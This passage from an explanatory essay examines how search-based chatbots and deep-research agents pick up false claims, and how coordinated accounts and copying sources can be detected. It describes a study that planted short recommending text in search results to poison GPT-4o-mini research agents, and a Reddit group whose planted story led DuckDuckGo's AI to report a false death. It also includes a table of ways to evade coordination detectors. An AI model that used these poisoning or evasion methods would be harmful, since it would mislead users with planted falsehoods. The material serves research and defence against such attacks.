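The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact tried something closer to an experiment. From February 2026, it asked three Gemini models, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 about false claims just before publishing its articles on those claims, then asked again afterwards. In August it reported 39 major errors from the first five months.

Full Fact did not say how many answers it had checked, so its 39 errors can't be converted into a failure rate and compared with NPR's result. The tasks also differed. Most of Full Fact's errors concerned images and videos, such as a fake photograph of a broken aircraft window that Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all called real. A model that misidentifies a picture may not have been weighing anyone's testimony. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said that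 Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and that the claims were "consistently debunked" when Google retested them on the Gemini website.

Full Fact lists chatbot errors on 33 claims before its articles appeared and on six afterwards. Five of those six continued an earlier error. In the other, Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but introduced a new error by denying that he was the mayor. Several corrected answers cited the fact checks. One reliable article can therefore sometimes correct a chatbot's answer even when many unreliable articles repeat the false claim, which supports the explanation based on gaps in coverage.

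However, the comparison has no control group. Other outlets may have debunked the same claims in the meantime, and chatbots can change their answers for no evident reason. When Alyukov and colleagues repeated identical prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts differed 17% of the time on average. Full Fact could isolate the effect of its articles by also asking the chatbots twice about claims whose articles it held back.

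### Short comments on pages that search often finds

A chatbot can also pick up a false claim on a well-covered subject if its searches keep returning the same page and anyone can add to it. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech studied this risk in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026). Deep-research agents run many searches and write a report with citations. The researchers gave 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants and antivirus software, to three open deep-research systems that used GPT-4o-mini. Sites where users post, mainly Reddit, supplied 17–23% of the pages the systems retrieved, and the same few pages kept recurring.

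The researchers used software to intercept the search results and add about 13 words recommending an invented product or business. They posted nothing online. The added text looked like an ordinary claim rather than a hidden command. The table compares adding it to one page with adding it to three.

| System | Agent received the text, one page → three | Report named the product, if received | Report named the product, all questions |
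|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% → 66% | 51% → 62% | 31% → 41% |
| STORM | 76% → 88% | 49% → 52% | 37% → 46% |
| OmniThink | 57% → 79% | 38% → 42% | 22% → 33% |

These figures suggest that if the extra pages had only made the text easier to find, the share of all reports naming the product would have risen to roughly 33% for Co-STORM, 43% for STORM and 30% for OmniThink. The actual shares were 3 to 8 points higher. Repetition may have made the claim more persuasive, but differences this size could also be due to chance or to where the extra pages appeared in the results. For STORM and OmniThink, most of the gain came from the search returning the text more often.

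The main cause was therefore the search system, which kept returning a few pages that anyone could edit. Triedman told 404 Media that many such systems treat similarity to the user's question as a sign of accuracy. There was also no competing information about the invented products, though this did not always make them convincing. When STORM received the text, it always named an invented roadside-assistance service but never named an invented cryptocurrency.

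The results may not apply to the leading commercial systems. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and Zhang and colleagues could not test the attack on OpenAI's or Google's agents without posting false text on the live web. They counted the agents' citations instead, and user-posted pages made up 12.1% of those from Gemini Deep Research but 0.4% of those from OpenAI's system. Moderators might also delete a planted comment before a search engine indexes it. Still, moderators of a Reddit group about medical supplements reported similar attempts. In a simulation with 460 questions about supplements, text planted on one page caused an invented compound to appear in Co-STORM's reports 10% of the time.

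### A president who had not died of rabies

Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit group that began in January 2026, openly plant absurd false stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. The group had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026).

Its one reported success came in June, when DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes summaries above search results, told users that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo corrected the answer and said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the system.

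The group's many posts supplied the story, but there is no evidence that their number influenced the model's answer. The summary cited only one page that made the claim. Although the case looks like evidence flooding, and OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) attributes the answer to a coordinated campaign, poor selection of search results and a lack of pages denying something so absurd are more likely causes.

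The lack of wider coverage in Search Assist's results was also strong evidence against the story. Every major news organisation would report a president's death within minutes, so the claim should be almost impossible to believe when a search finds it only on an obscure site. Reddit has not acted against the group because it considers the posts obvious satire, but the satire was much less obvious once WKNA49 had published the story as news.

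## Detecting coordinated accounts and copying sources

A reader who finds a story on fifty Pravda sites can count it as one report only if they know that the sites belong to one network. A single page seldom contains enough evidence to establish this, so investigators compare many accounts or websites and look for similarities that independent authors would be unlikely to produce.

### A secret service on Twitter

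Before South Korea's 2012 presidential election, the country's secret service agents posed as ordinary citizens on Twitter. Researchers rarely know for certain who took part in such a campaign, but this one led to a trial whose proceedings included a list of accounts. *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019) compared those accounts with ordinary users from the same period.

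Traces of joint activity separated the two groups better than the features of individual accounts did. One such trace is co-tweeting, in which several accounts post the same message at about the same time. The researchers also used these patterns to find other accounts that had probably taken part. The campaign's influence on Twitter as a whole seems to have been limited at best.

Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, attribute such traces to the campaigns' use of people who post as a job. These agents are less motivated than real supporters and save effort by pasting one text into several accounts. In the campaigns that Twitter made public, an average of 74% of the accounts had co-tweeted or shared the same post together, which ordinary users hardly ever did. The figure would mean little if Twitter had used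 co-tweeting to find the accounts, but it apparently had not, according to *It's not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter* (2019), a Washington Post article by the same researchers about eight campaigns.

### From a shared trace to a cluster

Detection generally starts with choosing which traces of coordination to look for. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, used five: sharing the same posts, sharing the same links, using the same hashtags, writing similar text, and resharing an account's posts within ten seconds. A shared link can be enough to detect a crude campaign. *Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams* (2010) describes a group of accounts that posted 929 tweets in 138 minutes, all linking to a site that smeared a candidate in a Massachusetts election.

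The investigator next lists which accounts left which traces, and connects accounts that share more traces than chance would explain. Rare traces should count for more than common ones. Finally, the investigator examines the resulting clusters, for example by reading their posts and checking when the accounts were opened.

Suppose 200 accounts are discussing cuts to a ferry service, and each posts 10 links from a pool of 1,000 equally popular ones. Two accounts that choose independently have about a 1 in 12,000 chance of sharing three or more links. But 200 accounts form 19,900 pairs, so one or two pairs will probably share that many by luck. If an investigator connects every pair that shares at least three links, an isolated connection is therefore weak evidence of coordination. But if six accounts are all connected to one another, 15 pairs share that many links, which luck can't plausibly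 explain.

This conclusion depends on the links being equally popular. If everyone chooses from the same 50 leading stories, 31% of independent pairs will share at least three. The same rule would then connect about 6,300 pairs and form large clusters of people who acted independently.

Timing raises the same difficulty, because many people react to news as soon as it appears. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, tested several models of chance on 26 known campaigns. The simplest scattered actions evenly over the whole period. The second kept each account's daily habits, and a third kept the rise and fall in each item's popularity. The campaign's signal was strong enough to detect easily in 84% of the networks under the simplest model, 54% under the second and 36% under the third. A model that attributes more coincidences to chance also attributes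 some real coordination to chance.

A dense cluster is not by itself evidence of coordination. Under the simplest model, the signal was too weak for easy detection in 31 of the 199 networks. A search algorithm still found a significantly dense cluster in 28 of those, but only 4 of these clusters contained significantly more campaign accounts than a random selection would. The simplest models recovered the known campaigns best, which may reflect how platforms chose those campaigns. If platforms mostly catch accounts that make no effort to hide, these methods will do worse against more careful accounts.

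Wang and colleagues reported strategic interaction among thirteen states' propaganda accounts. Pantè and colleagues later compared such accounts with ordinary users who discussed the same topics, to estimate how much similarity would arise by chance. They tested 197 combinations of countries and traces and found no significant sign of coordination between states. For instance, accounts run by Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had seemed suspiciously engaged with Qatar's, but the comparison gave no reason to think this was more than chance. The states may still have cooperated, but the similarities are not good evidence that they did.

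### Real people who coordinate

Activists also post the same slogans at the same time. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) treats coordination and inauthenticity as separate properties and reports that researchers have been much better at detecting coordination than at telling whether it is authentic.

For *Trend Alert*, Jakesch, Garimella and colleagues (2021) joined 600 WhatsApp groups that supported the Bharatiya Janata Party and found 75 campaigns from the 2019 Indian general election in which organisers sent members lists of ready-made tweets. The campaigns produced hundreds of nationwide Twitter trends. The case is borderline. The party had wide popular backing, so it would be wrong to dismiss the groups' members as fake, but other Twitter users couldn't see that the posts came from a list.

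When a party's supporters post a ready-made tweet, a platform has to decide whether they broke its rules. Weighing the tweets as evidence is easier. A thousand supporters posting the tweet is good evidence that the party has a thousand active supporters. But if the tweet says that a bridge has collapsed and none of them checked, their posts count as one report of the collapse.

### When AI rewrites every post

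Coordinated campaigns no longer need to copy text. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) reports that people recognise AI-written text with 50–52% accuracy, barely better than guessing, and argues that coordination becomes visible only across many messages.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, measured how well detectors identify coordinated channels. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran in 2025. They added invented campaign channels to the data, without posting anything online. A Qwen model wrote the posts for these channels, mixing ordinary commentary with a fictional claim. The scores below give the chance that a detector ranks a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random real one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

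| What the detector compares | Easier campaign | Score | Harder campaign | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Every post reworded | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting times | Posts within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Shared words | Reworded claims with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Reworded vague claims | 0.74–0.80 |
| Meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vague post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

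A detector for shared links worked perfectly when the posts contained one but was useless otherwise. Comparing the meanings of posts detected campaigns that reworded their messages, or even translated them between English and Russian, as long as the campaign posted often.

The scores of 0.87 and 0.94 for quiet campaigns overstate how well detection worked. Real channels greatly outnumbered campaign channels, so an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one from a campaign. In the hardest case, a threshold low enough to catch 80% of the campaign also flagged 16.6% of the real channels. With 10 campaign channels and about 195 real ones, that means 8 correct detections and about 32 false alarms.

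The false alarms were also uneven, covering about 30% of the channels that collect open-source intelligence or offer alternative views of geopolitics, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli ones, though some of these groups were small. Antonakaki and Ioannidis explain that the flagged channels often relay the same sources. Counting them as separate confirmations would therefore be a mistake, even though they don't belong to the campaign.

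The same detectors did little better than guessing in a simulated Telegram where AI wrote the ordinary channels too. Those channels were about 40 times more similar to one another than real ones, so the campaign didn't stand out. Ordinary accounts on real platforms could also become more alike as more people write with AI. A cluster might also have no organiser. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control.

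### Copying leaves shared mistakes

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a method for combining data from sources that disagree, such as websites that list facts, when some have copied from others. The method relies on shared mistakes, which are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers.

Let ε be the chance that a source gets a fact wrong on its own, n the number of equally likely wrong answers, and c the share of a copier's values that it copies. Each fact that two sources both list then multiplies the odds that one copies the other by

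- (1 − ε + cε) / (1 − ε) if they give the same true value,
- (cn + ε − cε) / ε if they give the same false value,
- 1 − c if they give different values.

In a test on real bookshops, Dong and colleagues used ε = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8, which makes these factors 1.2, about 400 and 0.2. Suppose two websites each list five ferry departures, and the initial probability that one copies the other is 20%.

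| Shared true times | Shared false times | Different times | Chance of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 38% |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 9% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 99.5% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 97% |

One shared error outweighs everything else, but the factor of 400 holds only if wrong times are spread evenly. If half of all wrong listings give last year's departure time because many sites are out of date, the factor is only about 16. Dong and colleagues offer a version of the method that allows for such common mistakes.

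A suspected copier still deserves part of a vote, since it may have found or checked some values itself. Dong and colleagues take the sources in turn and multiply each one's vote by 1 − cP for every earlier source that gave the same value. P is the probability that one of the two sources copies the other, and c is the probability that a copier copied any given value rather than finding it independently. If c is 0.8, three sources agree and P is 0.4 for each pair, their votes are 1, 0.68 and 0.46, or 2.14 in total. If P is 0.99, the total falls to 1.25.

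### Estimating truth, accuracy and copying together

To use shared errors, the method has to know which values are errors, but it also has to know who copied whom before it can decide which values are true. Dong and colleagues solve this by going round in a loop. They start with a guess at every source's accuracy, estimate who copied, count the discounted votes, revise the accuracies and repeat. A source with accuracy A has a vote of

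ln[nA / (1 − A)]

before the discount, so more accurate sources count for more.

In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Source 1 is always right. Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3, which is mostly wrong, so simple voting gets three of the five employers wrong. The loop gradually recovers each source's real accuracy.

| Estimated accuracy | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
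|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| After round 4 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| After round 11 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Actual share correct | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The method that accounts for copying picks the right employer for all five people from the fourth round on. A method that estimated accuracy but ignored copying would have favored the three related sources, because they confirm one another and so appear reliable. In one of the researchers' simulations, such methods did worse than simple voting.

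The bookshop test used author lists for 1,263 books from 877 online shops, and checked the results against the covers of 100 of the books. Simple voting gave the right authors for 71 books. Allowing for the shops' accuracy alone raised this to 79, allowing for copying between shops alone to 83, and allowing for both to 87. Treating similar author lists as partial agreement added two more.

The method resists simple mass copying better than subtler deception. In a simulation with 25 ordinary sources, even 1,000 sources that copied all of a single liar's values could not change one fact. But four sources were enough to change one fact when the liar was right about everything else and the others copied only 80% of its values. Changing five facts under the same conditions took more than 700 sources. When the liar was right about only half of the other facts and the rest copied only half of its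 values, the sources looked independent, and 100 or fewer could change 50 facts.

### Rewarding informative agreement

A language model can turn retrieved documents into something like a table of facts. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) describes a method for this called Truthful Text Summarization. A model divides the documents into two groups, summarises each group and splits the summaries into single claims. It then records whether each document supports, contradicts or doesn't address the claims from the other group, so no document contributes to the claims used to assess it.

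The system scores each pair of documents by how often they agree on the same claim, minus how often one's verdict on a claim matches the other's verdict on a different claim. Suppose half the claims are true and two documents each judge 90% of them correctly and independently. They agree on the same claim 82% of the time and match across different claims 50% of the time, so their score is 0.32. Two documents that contradict every claim agree 100% of the time in both comparisons, so they score 0. Each document's final score is its average score with all the others, and the system drops low-scoring documents before it writes the answer.

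Jiang and colleagues tested this on two sets of questions. Each question came with four reliable documents, one that was correct but very short, one that contained a plausible falsehood and one that contained a prompt injection.

| Correct answers | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Only claims with majority support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Truthful Text Summarization | 72.3% | 77.1% |

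The improvement is large, but part of it probably comes from removing the injected instructions. In another test, four added documents that contradicted every claim scored close to zero, while majority scoring ranked a malicious document above the truthful ones.

Those four colluders were easy to defeat because they ignored what the claims were about. Agreement among copies of a false article looks much more informative. The method's guarantees assume independent sources, and copying breaks that assumption. Suppose a search returns four honest documents like those above and four copies of an invented article that supports half the claims at random. Any two copies score 0.5 together, and a copy paired with an honest document scores 0. Averaged over its pairings with the other seven documents, each copy scores 0.21, higher than the 0.14 for each honest document.

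The experiments could not reveal this problem because the four reliable documents were paraphrases of one reference answer, so the method gave high scores to copies that happened to be right. Copy detection would help. If the system recognised the four false copies and kept only one, that document would score 0 and the genuine ones would score 0.24.

### What reaches the model

A language model that answers from search results usually gets a few passages, perhaps with titles and web addresses, but no posting times, account histories or record of who shares whose posts. It also gets too few facts from each source to compare the sources' mistakes. A more capable model can't fully make up for the missing evidence, because reports alone don't always contain enough information to identify copies.

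The search system, or the platform behind it, often has more information about sources. Telegram, for example, records the original channel, message and time of every forwarded post. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest using account history, changes in network position and the direction of influence, and Jiang and colleagues allow for weights based on a source's past reliability. A system could include such signals with each passage, though people can evade most of them.

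| Signal | What it can reveal | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|
| When the system first saw the page | Which version came first | Plant the claim before anyone else writes about it |
| Record of a forward or repost | The original post | Retype the post instead |
| Pages with the same text or rare errors | Likely copies | Reword the text and vary the errors |
| Age and history of the account | Accounts made for a campaign | Buy old accounts or build them up slowly |
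| Accounts that often act together | Coordinated clusters | Post rarely and at different times |
| Past accuracy | Unreliable sources | Be accurate for years, then lie once |

All of these are harder to fake than a page's description of itself. Anyone can backdate an article, credit a news agency that never ran the story, or write that a reporter confirmed it with the harbour. Antonakaki and Ioannidis excluded two Telegram channels from their data because they presented themselves as international news outlets but appeared to be unofficial copies. Ten pages that each name a different invented witness would look like ten evidence roots.

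Even a small chance of forgery makes such declarations much less valuable. Suppose ten reports say that a ferry left before noon, each is right 70% of the time, and all ten claim to come from separate observers. If the claims of independence are certainly honest, the probability that the ferry left before noon is 99.98%. If there is a 10% chance that one person wrote all ten reports from a single observation, it is only 76%. Ten separate observers with 70% accuracy would seldom all agree, so the agreement among the reports raises the chance of forgery from 10% to 80%.

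Forgery can also make independent reports look like copies. Someone who wants to discredit a true story could republish it on a disreputable site with a false, earlier date. A system that relied on the date would treat the original report as the copy and might discard the only eyewitness report.
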